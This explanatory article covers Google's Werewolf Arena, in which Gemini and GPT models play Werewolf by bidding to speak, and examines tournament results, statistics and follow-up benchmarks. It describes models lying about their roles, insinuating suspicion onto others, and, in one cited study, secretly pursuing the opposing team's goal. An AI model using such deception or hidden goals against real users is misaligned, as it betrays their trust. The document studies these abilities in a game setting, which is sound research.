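# Werewolf Arena: Google's 2024 test of language models that bid for the chance to speak

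## The game, the agents and the models

Werewolf Arena is a software framework in which large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, play the party game Werewolf against one another. The Google Research paper *Werewolf Arena* (Bailis, Friedhoff and Chen, 2024) introduced the framework in July 2024 and reported a tournament between Google's Gemini models and OpenAI's GPT models. Some models had to lie about who they were, the others had to work out who was lying, and all had to bid for the chance to speak.

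### The game

Werewolf sets a small group of players, the Werewolves, against a larger group. The Werewolves know who their teammates are, while everyone else starts out knowing only their own role. The game alternates between night and day. At night, the Werewolves secretly pick a player to remove. By day, the survivors, including the Werewolves, argue over who the Werewolves might be and vote to exile a suspect. The larger group wins if it exiles every Werewolf, and the Werewolves win if they last until the others no longer outnumber them. A Werewolf therefore spends the day posing as innocent, joining the search and trying to turn suspicion on someone else.

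Dimitry Davidoff, then a psychology student at Moscow State University, invented the game in 1986 under the name Mafia. He dates the first session to the spring of 1987, after which the game spread through dormitories and summer camps. Davidoff told The World (2014), a radio programme, that the popular Soviet games of his day all pitted "us" against "them". In Mafia, the ordinary players cannot tell who "they" are. He designed it partly to understand the history of the Communist regime. With the KGB in place of the mafia, the game depicts the Stalin years, when anyone might be an informant. The NYU Game Center credits Mafia with starting the social deduction genre. In 1997 the American game designer Andrew Plotkin replaced the mafia with werewolves because he thought a monster that looks human by day was better suited to the role of hidden enemy.

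Talk helps perfect players surprisingly little in the basic game. In *Mafia*, Braverman, Etesami and Mossel (2008) analysed a version in which the only secret information is who belongs to the mafia, known only to its members. They proved that the citizens can do no better than eliminate someone at random each day. To choose that person, all the players announce a number at the same moment, and the remainder when the sum is divided by the number of players determines who is eliminated. The mafia cannot rig the result, because one honest random number is enough to make it random. No other scheme does better, because mafia members can copy the citizens' behaviour exactly until they hold a majority.

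Under those assumptions, the two sides have comparable chances when the number of mafia members is on the order of the square root of the total number of players. In a simulation with 10,000 players, 50 mafia members won almost half the time. Braverman and colleagues showed that if one citizen is a detective, who secretly learns one player's allegiance each round, the mafia needs a fixed share of all players to keep its chances level.

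Davidoff's original rules had no detective, but most later versions include one, usually called the Seer in Werewolf. A Seer who finds a Werewolf still has to persuade the other players, who have no proof that the speaker isn't a Werewolf pretending to be the Seer.

### Why researchers use it

Real players sometimes contradict themselves, defend a partner too warmly, or vote in ways that do not fit what they said. People who study deception by language models are interested in these slips and in whether other players notice them.

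Deliberate deception is also easier to establish in Werewolf than in ordinary conversation, because the software that deals the roles keeps a record of them. A researcher can check a Werewolf's claim to be the Doctor against that record. *WOLF*, another framework built on the game, analysed 7,230 individual statements from 100 simulated games for deception. Each speaker rated its own honesty, every other player rated how deceptive the statement seemed, and the framework sorted deceptions into omission, distortion, fabrication and misdirection.

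Werewolf also needs no special equipment, because it can be played entirely in words. Foaster's *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals*, a benchmark whose design builds on Werewolf Arena, calls the game a natural testbed partly because it is "language-only" and adversarial. The models' version differs from the one people play in a room, where a tremor or a glance can give a liar away, because models have only the words and the votes to go on.

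Kelly (2026) argued for Werewolf on safety grounds in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, when Google DeepMind and the data-science platform Kaggle added the game to Game Arena, their public site for contests between models. Because a model can play both sides, the game tests how well it detects manipulation as a villager and how well it manipulates as a Werewolf, with nothing real at stake. The results are evidence of ability, but they are weak evidence of whether the same model would deceive a user who had asked for honest help, because the rules tell a Werewolf to deceive.

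### Werewolf Arena's rules

Every game in Werewolf Arena has eight players. Six form the village team, which consists of the Seer, the Doctor and four ordinary Villagers.

| Role | Number | Action at night | Knowledge at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Werewolf | 2 | Choose a player to remove | Who the other Werewolf is |
| Seer | 1 | Learns one player's role | Own role only |
| Doctor | 1 | Protects one player from removal | Own role only |
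| Villager | 4 | None | Own role only |

A round consists of one night and the following day. The night actions happen simultaneously, so nobody can react to anyone else's choice before morning. The Doctor must guess whom the Werewolves will attack, and if the guess is right, nobody leaves the game that night.

The day begins with a debate of at most eight turns, each a single statement by one player. Then everyone votes. A player who receives more than half of all the votes is exiled. If nobody does, the next night begins without an exile. The village team wins when both Werewolves are out of the game. The Werewolves win as soon as they equal or outnumber the village team.

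With these numbers, the village has little room for error. Suppose the Doctor guesses wrong on the first night. Seven players, two of them Werewolves, start the first debate, and it takes four votes to exile someone. If the village exiles one of its own and the Werewolves remove another player that night, two Werewolves and three others remain. An exile now takes three votes, so the Werewolves, voting together, have to win over just one member of the village team. A second mistaken exile leaves two against two, and the Werewolves win. They also win if the village never agrees on anyone to exile and four night attacks succeed.

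Random exile, which Braverman and colleagues studied, gives a rough baseline for a game of this size. Without a Seer or a Doctor, a village that exiles a random player every day has a 2/7 chance of exiling a Werewolf on the first day. If it does, it goes on to win with probability 7/15. After a wrong first exile, that probability is 2/15. Its overall chance of winning is 2/7 × 7/15 + 5/7 × 2/15 = 8/35, or about 23%. Any improvement on this comes from the special roles or from mistakes by the Werewolves.

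Bailis and colleagues concede that their simplified game does not capture the full complexity of a real game. The cap on turns is probably the biggest difference. On the first day, seven agents make eight statements in total, while seven people around a table can interrupt, question each other and return to a point for half an hour.

### How the agents work

An agent in Werewolf Arena is a language model together with the prompts and memory that the framework supplies. A rule-based program called the Game Master acts as referee. It moves the game from phase to phase, prompts the agents for their actions and applies the results. Each kind of action has its own prompt, so a Werewolf receives one prompt when choosing a victim at night and another when voting the next day.

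A language model does not by itself retain anything between requests, so the framework has to supply past events each time. It does this through what Bailis and colleagues call observational memory, a record of the events that player has witnessed. Two agents running on the same model can therefore have different information. For example, the result of a Seer's investigation belongs only in the Seer's memory unless the Seer tells the others.

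At the end of each round, every agent also writes a summary of the debate to take into later rounds. This keeps the material manageable, but it means that each agent relies partly on its own account of what happened. An agent that leaves an important contradiction out of its summary may not be able to use it later in the game. When the villagers fail to catch a Werewolf, the cause could be poor summaries or poor judgement of character, and the game's result alone isn't enough to tell which.

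Whenever an agent has to choose a player, for example to protect or to vote for, the prompt lists the candidates. The models tended to pick the first or last option, so with a fixed list the players at the top and bottom would have drawn more attacks and votes regardless of what they said. Bailis and colleagues therefore shuffled the names. Shuffling makes the game fair by spreading the bias evenly over the players, but it does not remove it. A model that votes for the first name on a shuffled list is still ignoring the debate, which adds noise to the outcome.

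### The six models and the two aims

The tournament used six models. Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash came from Google, which employed the authors, and GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo came from OpenAI. Newer models have long superseded all six. By January 2026, according to Kelly, two models of the Gemini 3 generation held the top places on Game Arena's Werewolf leaderboard. The 2024 matches are thus a poor guide to what present models can do, but the questions they raised about how to measure deception in a group still apply.

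Bailis and colleagues wanted to observe when a model speaks as well as what it says. If every player speaks in a fixed order, silence carries no meaning because nobody chose it. In a human game, the choice matters a good deal. A Seer who has found a Werewolf can announce it at once and risk being removed that night, or wait and risk being removed before telling anyone. An accused player can answer immediately or wait for the accusation to fade. Werewolf Arena makes these choices observable by having each agent bid from 0 to 4 for the next turn to speak.

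The researchers also wanted to compare models. Several earlier Werewolf papers they cite describe attempts to build a stronger player, for instance through reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and reward. For a comparison, every model gets the same prompts, kind of memory and rules, so that differences in play can be put down to the models. The control is imperfect, since a prompt may suit one family of models better than another, but it is much tighter than in a contest between agents that separate teams have each tuned to win.

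Bailis and colleagues also expected such a contest to stay useful longer than a fixed set of questions, which stops being useful once models can answer nearly all of them. They argue that Werewolf cannot be "definitively 'solved'", because each player competes to outsmart its opponents, and those opponents improve as the field does. But a win rate can't be interpreted without knowing how strong the opponents were. A model that wins most of its games as a Werewolf may be good at lying, or the villagers it played against may have been easy to fool.

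## How agents bid for a turn

In Werewolf Arena, agents bid to speak before each of the eight turns in a debate, rather than following a set order. The winner makes one statement to the group. Who speaks therefore depends on each agent's goals, how it interprets the bidding scale, and which agents were just mentioned.

### One turn, step by step

A turn begins when the Game Master asks the agents how much they want to speak next. Each agent reasons in private and returns a whole number from 0 to 4, on a scale where Bailis and colleagues defined the meaning of each number.

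| Bid | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | Prefers to watch and listen for now |
| 1 | Has some general thoughts to share |
| 2 | Has something critical and specific to contribute |
| 3 | Considers it absolutely urgent to speak next |
| 4 | Must respond because someone has addressed it directly |

"Werewolf Arena" describes the bidding scale as having four levels, although it has five. The count may leave out 0, which is a request to stay silent.

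The highest bidder speaks, and then the bidding starts again. If several agents tie for the highest bid, a random draw decides who speaks, with better odds for players mentioned in the previous turn.

Each agent bids for the turn before writing its statement. Tanaka, Uchiyama and colleagues point out in *Beyond What to Say* (2026) that the bid is a single quantity, which the agent works out without considering any particular statement. An agent can bid 4 and then have little to add, or bid 0 when the statement it would have written might have changed the vote.

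Bailis and colleagues do not specify how much a mention improves a player's chances in the draw, whether agents can see one another's bids, or whether the player who has just spoken may bid again. One player could take all eight turns if repeat bids are allowed, but at most four if they are not.

*Even More Deception* (Fauchard, Carichon and colleagues, 2026), a study built on Werewolf Arena, describes a version in which every player bids before every turn. If bids tie, a player whom someone has just mentioned has priority, which is a stronger advantage than better odds in a random draw. Readers therefore can't use this account to determine how the original handles the details that Bailis and colleagues left out.

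### Ginger and Jackson

To illustrate the bidding, Bailis and colleagues describe a game in which the Seer exposes a player called Ginger as a Werewolf. Ginger and the other Werewolf, Jackson, both bid 4, while everyone else bids 0 or 2. Both Werewolves' private reasoning is about defending Ginger.

Ginger's bid fits the definition of 4, because the Seer had just accused Ginger and the accusation called for an answer. Jackson had no such accusation to answer, so by the scale's definitions it could bid at most 3, for an urgent wish to speak, which would have lost to Ginger's 4. Jackson's reasoning suggests that the agent chose 4 to win the turn, though the model may instead have treated the scale as a plain measure of urgency and paid little attention to the definition of 4. Either way, Jackson bid because of a secret alliance, which it would have had no occasion to act on under a fixed speaking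 order.

With these bids, a Werewolf is certain to answer the Seer. Ginger is more likely to speak than Jackson, but the exact odds depend on the unstated weight of a mention. If a mention counted double, the probability would be 2/3 for Ginger and 1/3 for Jackson. Under the rule that Fauchard and colleagues describe, Ginger would be certain to speak.

The village team has just received the most useful information it can get, but its members bid too low to discuss it. Under the bid definitions, a villager who bids 2 has something critical and specific to contribute, but cannot speak until both Werewolves lower their bids.

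If the players could see the bids, Jackson's 4 might reveal the partnership, and a careful Werewolf would have to bid lower to avoid suspicion. Even when bids are hidden, players can infer something about them from the order of speakers. If Jackson won the draw, an attentive villager could work out that Jackson had bid at least as high as Ginger, who had an obvious reason to bid 4.

### What a free bid encourages

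The winning bidder in Werewolf Arena gives up nothing for the turn, whereas bidders in an ordinary auction must pay if they win and so have a reason not to offer more than the prize is worth to them. Fauchard and colleagues state that their version has no bidding budget, so a player can bid any number at every turn. An agent that wants a turn even slightly therefore gains nothing by bidding less than 4.

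If every agent followed that logic, the bids would carry no information and the draw alone would decide who spoke. Suppose seven players all bid 4, and one of them was just mentioned, which doubles that player's weight in the draw. That player would speak next with probability 1/4, and each of the others with probability 1/8. In the games, agents often bid 0, especially early in a debate, presumably because language models follow the wording of the scale to some extent.

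Speaking also carries risks that bidding does not. Another player may later notice a contradiction in a statement, and a player who leads the discussion becomes an attractive target for the Werewolves at night. Silence is also risky because others may take it as evasion. Fauchard and colleagues saw signs of this trade-off when they told one player to care only about its own survival. Such players revealed their roles less often but did not survive significantly more often.

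Agents face no penalty for bidding high, so the system favours those that interpret the definitions loosely. An agent that bids 4 only when directly addressed will lose turns to one that bids 4 whenever a turn would be useful. If one model speaks more often than another, the difference may therefore reflect how literally they read the scale as well as their sense of timing.

*WOLF* introduced a penalty for overbidding. Its agents bid from 0 to 10, and those that often bid too high lose influence later, which gives them a reason to save high bids for moments that matter. Giving each agent a fixed number of points would do the same more directly. For example, if an agent had eight points per debate and each winning bid were deducted from them, it could win only twice by bidding 4.

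Each debate in Werewolf Arena has eight turns, barely more than one for each of the seven players on the first day. Any player who speaks twice may keep someone else from speaking at all. Bailis and colleagues set the limit so that everyone would have a chance to speak in the first round, but the bidding does not guarantee that everyone will speak. A Werewolf can gain from a turn without saying anything persuasive, because the Seer did not get that turn. Competition eases in later rounds, when fewer players share the eight turns. Bailis and colleagues noticed that those debates were occasionally repetitive.

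The eighth turn has a special value because nobody can reply to it before the vote. An agent that kept count of the turns could hold back an accusation until then, but another agent might outbid it or win the draw.

The scale also ranks being addressed above having something urgent to say. If a Seer who has discovered a Werewolf follows the definitions and bids 3, any player who bids 4 to answer a direct question will speak first, however trivial the question. The advantage in ties works in the same direction, so an accusation tends to give the accused the next turn. This gives innocent players a prompt chance to defend themselves and lets the village draw out someone who has been quiet. But a Seer who exposes a Werewolf can also expect a denial before anyone speaks in support.

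As Bailis and colleagues word the tie rule, mentioning a player improves that player's chances in a tie, even if the remark doesn't ask for a reply. Saying that Mason seems trustworthy helps Mason just as a question to Mason would. Agents can therefore affect who speaks next by naming other players, whether or not they intend to.

How often an agent speaks does not reliably reveal its goal. Fauchard and colleagues secretly gave one player a goal other than its team's, either its own survival or victory for the opposing side. They ran 30 games for each combination of model, role and goal, using four models. They found no consistent relationship between the player's goal and how often it spoke, and the differences they did find depended on the model and the role. Bids contain more information than the number of turns because they also record when an agent bid to speak and lost, but only the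 researchers can see that record when bids are hidden.

### How people take turns

Bailis and colleagues present bidding as an imitation of human group discussion, in which people weigh what they have to contribute against the flow of the conversation. Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson, who founded conversation analysis, the close study of recorded talk, gave a well-known account of how people decide who speaks next in *A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation* (1974). In tape recordings of natural conversations, they observed that people usually speak one at a time and follow each other with little or no gap, even though nobody has arranged the order beforehand.

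They explained this with a few rules that apply at each point where the current speaker's turn could be complete, which may be the end of a sentence, a phrase or even a single word.

1. If the speaker has selected someone, for instance by asking that person a question, the person selected has both the right and the obligation to speak next. Nobody else has that right.
2. If the speaker has not selected anyone, anyone may begin, and the first to start gets the turn.
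3. If nobody else begins, the speaker may continue but does not have to.

If the speaker continues, the rules apply again at the next point where the turn could end.

Bidding most closely resembles the way people put themselves forward to speak in conversation, but Werewolf Arena favors the agent that states the strongest wish to speak rather than whoever starts first. A person who is slow to start may never get to make an important point, whereas an agent with one can bid high and win the turn.

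In Werewolf Arena, a speaker can only partly choose who speaks next. In ordinary conversation, a question to Ginger would give Ginger the exclusive right to answer. In the game, it gives Ginger a reason to bid 4 and an advantage in a tie, but Jackson can still take the turn. Ginger can also bid 0 and leave the question unanswered. People around a table would notice that silence, but if bids are hidden, the other agents cannot tell whether Ginger avoided the question or lost the draw. Researchers can tell more easily because they can see the bids.

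Werewolf Arena has no pauses. In a human conversation, everyone can decline to speak, and the talk lapses for a while. In Werewolf Arena, the highest bid wins the turn even if it is 0, so when every agent asks to listen, the draw still makes one of them speak. The bids also contain no information about timing. If a person hesitates for three seconds before denying an accusation, the others may read something into the delay, but a bid of 4 looks the same however long the model took to produce it. Some later systems bring timing back by letting agents decide when to send a message.

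Agents also cannot interrupt each other. Sacks and colleagues found that people in conversation often talk at the same time, but only briefly. This happens partly because the first to start wins the turn, which encourages people to begin as early as they can. They may also misjudge when a speaker is about to finish. A speaker is initially entitled to just one unit, such as a sentence, before someone else may come in. In Werewolf Arena, the winner of a turn always completes its whole statement, so nobody can challenge its first claim before it moves on to a second. A long statement also uses up no more of the debate than a short one.

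Exchanges between two people do carry over from ordinary conversation. Sacks and colleagues noted that the person who spoke just before the current speaker is especially likely to speak next, and that this lets people check whether they have heard and understood each other. The tie rule can have a similar effect in Werewolf Arena. If one player accuses another and the accused names the accuser in reply, each has a reason to bid 4 in turn. Because a day has only eight turns, two players arguing can use up most of it, whereas in a conversation of unlimited length the others can wait for the exchange to finish.

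The fixed limit also means that a Werewolf Arena debate ends after the eighth statement, even if that statement accuses a player who has not yet spoken. Ordinary conversations rarely stop just after someone has asked another person a question, because the question obliges that person to reply. Sacks and colleagues observed that the rules of formal debates settle the order and length of turns beforehand. Werewolf Arena similarly fixes the number of turns, but leaves their order to the players.

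### Other ways to choose the speaker

The simplest alternative to bidding is a fixed or random order. It can give everyone the same number of turns, and no player can dominate by constantly asking to speak. But an accused player may have to wait through several other turns before answering, and researchers learn nothing about when an agent would choose to talk.

Nonomura and Mori (2024), in *Who Speaks Next?*, compared a random order with two other speaking rules in a murder mystery, a role-playing game in which the players question one another to find a killer. They generated 50 conversations of ten turns under each rule, with four agents playing the characters. The random order gave every agent one turn per round. In one of these conversations, three characters in a row questioned a fourth, Takeshi, before Takeshi could answer.

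Another rule was similar to Werewolf Arena's bidding. Each agent chose whether to speak or listen and rated the importance of its own thoughts from 0 to 9. Among the agents that chose to speak, the one with the highest rating got the turn, with ties broken at random. Nonomura and Mori found that an agent with high ratings often monopolised the conversation. In their example, a character called Kozue took five turns in a row, asking questions without giving the others time to reply.

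Nonomura and Mori's preferred rule added the human practice of a speaker selecting who talks next. A language model checked each statement for a question or another remark that called for a response from a particular character. If it found one, that character spoke next. Otherwise, the importance ratings determined who spoke. Nonomura and Mori then had GPT-4 count the statements that disrupted each conversation, for example by ignoring a question or repeating an earlier point. The count was typically about one in ten turns with their preferred rule, but ranged from one to eight with either of the other rules.

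This is evidence that a system based purely on how much agents want to speak needs some way to give agents a chance to answer. Werewolf Arena does this with the top level of its bidding scale and with its tie rule, though neither guarantees a reply. It is uncertain how widely the result applies, because all the conversations came from a single murder mystery and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo produced the importance ratings. A stronger model might have been less likely to monopolise the discussion.

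Werewolf Arena's designers were also not quite aiming for an orderly conversation. A rule that makes agents respond properly to one another can hide which of them would rather have stayed silent. If the accused had been obliged to answer, Jackson could not have stepped in for Ginger, and the researchers would not have seen the attempt.

AutoGen, a platform for building systems of language-model agents, has a group chat manager that uses a language model to pick the next speaker based on the conversation so far. Bailis and colleagues thought this approach could work well but rejected it because it takes the decision away from the individual agents.

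A manager would create other problems in a game of hidden roles. A manager with access only to the public discussion cannot tell when the Seer has found a Werewolf and needs to speak. A manager with access to the roles might reveal them through its choice of speakers. In a tournament, the manager's choices would also influence every game, so a model might win partly because the manager called on it at convenient moments.

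The remaining alternative is to train models to take turns. One technique uses a "silence" token, which a model outputs when it chooses not to speak. Bailis and colleagues cite 2023 work by Wei and colleagues as an example.

*When2Speak* (2026) describes MultiLIGHT, the dataset from that work, as a crowdsourced collection of role-played group conversations. MultiLIGHT was meant to train agents both to decide when to speak and to say something suitable.

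Werewolf Arena's designers wanted to compare existing models under the same conditions, and training would have changed those models. Bidding requires only a prompt, so the researchers could use it with all six models through their companies' ordinary interfaces.

Later research gives some reason to doubt that prompting is enough. In a 2026 study, Bhagtani and colleagues asked language models whether to speak at points in existing conversations where the speaker might change. They concluded that models need explicit training to take turns in a way that suits the context. *When2Speak*, a dataset of synthetic group conversations labelled with decisions to speak or stay silent, discusses their study.

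Tanaka and colleagues point out that most research of this kind assumes the participants are cooperating. A cooperative agent stays quiet when it has nothing useful to add or when speaking would interrupt someone. A Werewolf player may stay quiet to protect a secret role or to delay an accusation, so a model trained on cooperative conversation could learn habits that hurt its play.

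## The matches between Gemini and GPT models

Bailis and colleagues ran their tournament in two phases. In the first, each model played only against models from its own company. It played ten games against each of the other two, five as the village team and five as the Werewolves, and five games against itself. The best model from each company then went through to a final.

| Stage | Matches | Games |
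|---|---|---|
| Gemini models against one another | 3 pairs, 10 games each | 30 |
| GPT models against one another | 3 pairs, 10 games each | 30 |
| Self-play | 6 models, 5 games each | 30 |
| Final | 1 pair, 10 games | 10 |

The Gemini and GPT models met only in the final, so the tournament covered seven of the fifteen possible pairings between the six models. The results don't directly show whether GPT-4o would have beaten Gemini 1.5 Flash, for instance. For each game, the software drew eight player names at random from a pool of 17 to keep the names from influencing the results.

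### Results

Gemini 1.5 Pro did better than the other two Gemini models, both as the Werewolves and as the village team. Among the OpenAI models, GPT-4 Turbo, which Bailis and colleagues call GPT-4, did slightly better than GPT-4o. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the stronger player overall in the final, and the researchers thought it did especially well as the village team.

GPT-4 reached the final on weak evidence that it was better than GPT-4o. Two equally good models that play each other ten times will tie 5–5 only about a quarter of the time. Otherwise, one of them will come out ahead by luck. GPT-4o could easily have advanced instead, and Gemini would then have faced an opponent that perhaps talked differently.

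### What ten games can establish

Bailis and colleagues acknowledge that ten games per pair may be too few for statistically robust results. An exact 95% confidence interval shows the size of the uncertainty by giving the range of true win rates reasonably compatible with the observed result. Suppose a team wins two games out of five. If its true win rate were 5%, it would win two or more only about 2.5% of the time. If its true win rate were 85%, it would win two or fewer about as rarely. The interval therefore runs from about 5% to 85%, excluding only very low and very high win rates.

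Ten games narrow the range only slightly. Gemini 1.5 Pro would win the final with any score of 6–4 or better, and the intervals for those scores are as follows.

| Games won out of 10 | 95% interval for the true win rate |
|---|---|
| 6 | 26% to 88% |
| 7 | 35% to 93% |
| 8 | 44% to 97% |
| 9 | 55% to almost 100% |
| 10 | 69% to 100% |

Gemini would have needed at least nine wins for the interval to exclude an even match. Two equal players would produce a score of 8–2 or more lopsided, in either direction, about 11% of the time.

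The results for each side are even weaker evidence. If the final divided the sides equally, as the earlier matches did, Gemini played five games as the village team. Even five wins out of five would give an interval of 48% to 100%, so no score could have shown on its own that Gemini's village team had a better than even chance against GPT-4's Werewolves.

Measuring moderate differences between models would take far more games. If the better model's true win rate is 60%, researchers need about 200 games to have an 80% chance of distinguishing that rate from 50%. If the true rate is 70%, they need about 50 games.

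### Whether the teams start level

A comparison between models is easier to interpret if the rules favour neither team. Bailis and colleagues checked this by having each model play against itself, so that both teams had the same ability. They report win rates of 40–60% for every model except GPT-3.5 and conclude that neither team had an inherent advantage.

Each model played five games against itself, so a village win rate of 40–60% means two or three wins. A village with a 50% chance of winning each game would get that result 62.5% of the time, but one with a 25% chance would still get it 35% of the time. One model's self-play record is therefore weak evidence about whether the game is balanced. GPT-3.5's result outside that range is also weak evidence, because about two of the six models would be expected to fall outside it even if the game were perfectly balanced for all of them.

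The combined record is somewhat more informative. The five models that stayed within the range played 25 games in total, and the village must have won between 10 and 15 of them. Ten wins would give an interval of about 21% to 61% for the village's win rate, and fifteen would give 39% to 79%. If the models are similar enough to combine, this rules out a game that the village almost never wins, but one team could still have a substantial advantage.

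The village would indeed rarely win if the players could not talk. Bailis and colleagues simulated 100,000 games without debate or a Seer, in which everyone voted at random, except that the Werewolves never voted for each other. The village won 1.2% of them. A village that exiles a random player every day can expect to win 23%. The simulated villages did much worse because the players voted separately, so few players received the majority needed for exile, while the Werewolves kept removing people at night. Much of the value of a debate may therefore come from getting the village to agree on a name, even if the name is no better than a guess.

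In *The Werewolf Among Us*, Jonnalagadda and Jones (2025) ran 19 games in Werewolf Arena with five models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The village won 11 games, or 57.9%, with an interval of about 34% to 80%. That range is wide enough to fit a balanced game or one that clearly favours either team. Some games differed from the original setup, with ten players and six turns per debate. The cost of running the models kept the sample small.

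Jonnalagadda and Jones contrast this figure with a village win rate of 37.4% in 163 games between people, and suggest that the models coordinate better. But the people played versions with additional roles, a single debate and vote, and no eliminations along the way, so the difference in win rates is poor evidence of a difference in skill.

### Good detection or poor deception

A win by Gemini's village team over GPT-4's Werewolves may reflect good detection or poor deception, which affects how to read the remark that Gemini excelled especially as the village team. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the final had ended like this:

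| Model | Wins as the village team | Wins as the Werewolves |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| GPT-4 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Gemini leads by two games in both columns. The two leads will always be equal, because every win for one model's village team is a loss for the other model's Werewolves. A match between two models therefore cannot show that one model's advantage lies mainly on the village side.

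Gemini did win one more game as the village team than as the Werewolves in this example, but so did GPT-4, because village teams won six of the ten games in the final. If the remark about Gemini is based on win counts, it reflects this village majority, which depended on both models and the rules.

Self-play can help to separate the two skills. Let *v* be a model's strength as the village team, *w* its strength as the Werewolves, and *m* any advantage that the rules give the village. On the log-odds scale, where an even chance is 0 and higher numbers mean better odds, a simple model of the game is:

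log-odds of a village win = *m* + *v* − *w*

The final provides one estimate with Gemini as the village and another with GPT-4 as the village. Subtracting the second from the first gives the sum of Gemini's leads in *v* and *w*, but not the size of each. In self-play, however, GPT-4's village faced GPT-4 Werewolves, as Gemini's village did in the final. Comparing the two villages' results cancels *m* and *w* and leaves Gemini's lead in *v*. Gemini's self-play games can isolate its lead in *w* in the same way.

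The tournament had too few games for this to work in practice. GPT-4's village team won either two or three of its five self-play games. Even if Gemini's village team had won all five games against the same Werewolves, Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, would give a *p*-value of 0.17 if GPT-4's team won two and 0.44 if it won three. Both are well above the usual threshold of 0.05.

*MultiAgentBench* (2025), a set of tests for cooperation and competition between agents, always uses GPT-4o for the Werewolves and changes the model that plays the village. This setup is meant to measure cooperation, which the paper argues matters more to the village because its special roles have to share information and protect one another.

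*Multi-agent KTO* (2025), which presents a method for training models to play Werewolf, measures deception by having the model under test play the Werewolves against a village played by GPT-4o. Besides wins, it records how often the Guard, a role similar to the Doctor, protected a Werewolf, and how often the Witch, who can poison a player, poisoned an innocent one. It also tracks abstentions from voting and the Seer's success in finding Werewolves. These counts capture more of each game than the final result does, but they still measure only how well a model can fool GPT-4o.

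Testing against several opponents reduces that dependence. The LessWrong post *carrot parsnip a social deduction game for llm evals* describes a much simpler game related to Werewolf, in which four "Carrots" try to find one secret "Parsnip". The players talk for three rounds and then vote once, with three votes needed to eliminate a player. The Carrots win only if they eliminate the Parsnip. Five inexpensive models played a 250-game tournament. Each model played 50 games on each side, against the same five models, including itself.

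Grok 4.1 Fast, from Elon Musk's company xAI, found the Parsnip in 39 of its 50 games as the Carrots, while the other four models found it in between 11 and 16. As the Parsnip, Grok won 32 games, fewer than the 38 won by Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. (Judging by the post's discussion of Grok, its results table has the headings for the two sides reversed.) Grok was much better than the others at detection but not at deception, which a match between only two models could not have shown.

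Even this result depends on the opponents, since a model that looks excellent at detecting weak liars can look hopeless against a strong one. In ten more games, Anthropic's stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the Parsnip against Grok, and Grok never caught it. In nine games that Sonnet played against itself under slightly different rules, the Carrots won three.

Later Werewolf benchmarks also separate the two abilities. Foaster rates each model separately as a Werewolf and as a villager, while *WOLF* assesses individual statements instead of relying only on who won.

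### How the two models talked

Bailis and colleagues also read the logs of the final. They found that both models analysed the debates, identified inconsistencies and used events from earlier rounds, but their speaking styles were very different.

GPT-4 spoke at length and formally, emphasized cooperation and consensus, and rarely expressed strong emotion. As a Werewolf, it tended to insinuate. In one game, it asked, "did anyone else notice how Mason seemed particularly keen on proving himself"? This cast doubt on Mason without making a definite accusation he could refute. Other GPT-4 Werewolves wondered aloud whether somebody might be cleverly arranging the eliminations.

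Gemini 1.5 Pro spoke less often and more briefly. Its remarks could be funny, sarcastic or openly frustrated. When a GPT-4 villager called Bert kept questioning a Gemini Werewolf, the Werewolf replied, "Did you find a 'Werewolf Detector' on Amazon?"

GPT-4's insinuations often backfired, because Gemini's villagers found the long, indirect statements suspicious. Bailis and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why Gemini won. Such hints may look suspicious because they show that the speaker wants to shift suspicion onto another player but give the others nothing to check. *carrot parsnip a social deduction game for llm evals* describes a similar pattern in its transcripts, where the Parsnips often lost because they were slightly too eager to cast suspicion without good evidence. GPT-4's Werewolves also took more turns than Gemini's, which gave the village more to find fault with.

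But GPT-4 was also long-winded and formal as a villager, so its manner alone could not distinguish a GPT-4 Werewolf from an innocent GPT-4 player. To show that its indirect style caused the losses, researchers would have to vary the style but keep the same model, for example by instructing GPT-4's Werewolves to make short, direct accusations in half of the games.

Bailis and colleagues also suggest that Gemini's informal style may be more relatable or believable. However, the only listeners in the final were other language models. People may well react differently to a sarcastic remark about Amazon, but the matches provide no evidence of this.

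### Recognising a style without detecting a lie

GPT-4's Werewolves may have given themselves away by their style of speech. In each game, one model played the entire village team and the other played both Werewolves. If the Doctor failed to save the first victim, a Gemini village began the first debate with five players who made short, informal remarks and two who made long, formal ones. A villager who voted for the two that sounded different would have found both Werewolves without noticing any lies or knowing that the teams ran on different models.

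Bailis and colleagues observed that each model seemed good at telling the two styles apart, and so at working out who was on the opposing side. They thought this helped explain Gemini's success as the village team, because GPT-4's Werewolves spoke more, which gave Gemini more chances to spot them. If they are right, some of the village's wins came from recognizing a writing style, which would be of little use against a liar who writes like everyone else.

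Other research confirms that models leave plenty of such clues. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) gave the same prompts to several models and trained a classifier to tell which model had written each answer. The classifier was highly accurate across many combinations of models, and could do better than chance from just the first few tokens (words or parts of words). Even among four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model, it was right 59.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The clue may therefore have been present in matches within each family too, though probably in a weaker form. However, the classifier was trained on many labelled examples, whereas an agent in Werewolf Arena has to notice the difference during a short debate.

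Writing style is a useful clue only for the village, since the Werewolves already know who is on which team. Villagers can use it only when two different models play each other, because in self-play everyone writes alike. If they do use it, village teams should win more often in matches between models than in self-play. Gemini's reportedly better record as the village team would fit this prediction, since it would mean that villages won more than half of the games in the final, but ten games are too few to distinguish this from luck.

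The same clue also distorts the comparison with self-play. Gemini's village team could recognise GPT-4's Werewolves by their style, while GPT-4's own village team could not. Subtracting one result from the other would count this advantage as part of Gemini's strength as a village. Having GPT-4o always play the Werewolves does not solve the problem either, because a village of GPT-4o players would be the only one without the clue.

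*carrot parsnip a social deduction game for llm evals* tested directly whether Grok's high detection score came from voting out whichever player did not sound like Grok. The author put four Grok players in a game with one player running on Claude Haiku 3, an older and weaker Anthropic model. In 50 games, Haiku was the Parsnip. In another 50, all five players were Carrots, and the group won by eliminating nobody. The players knew only that the two versions were equally likely.

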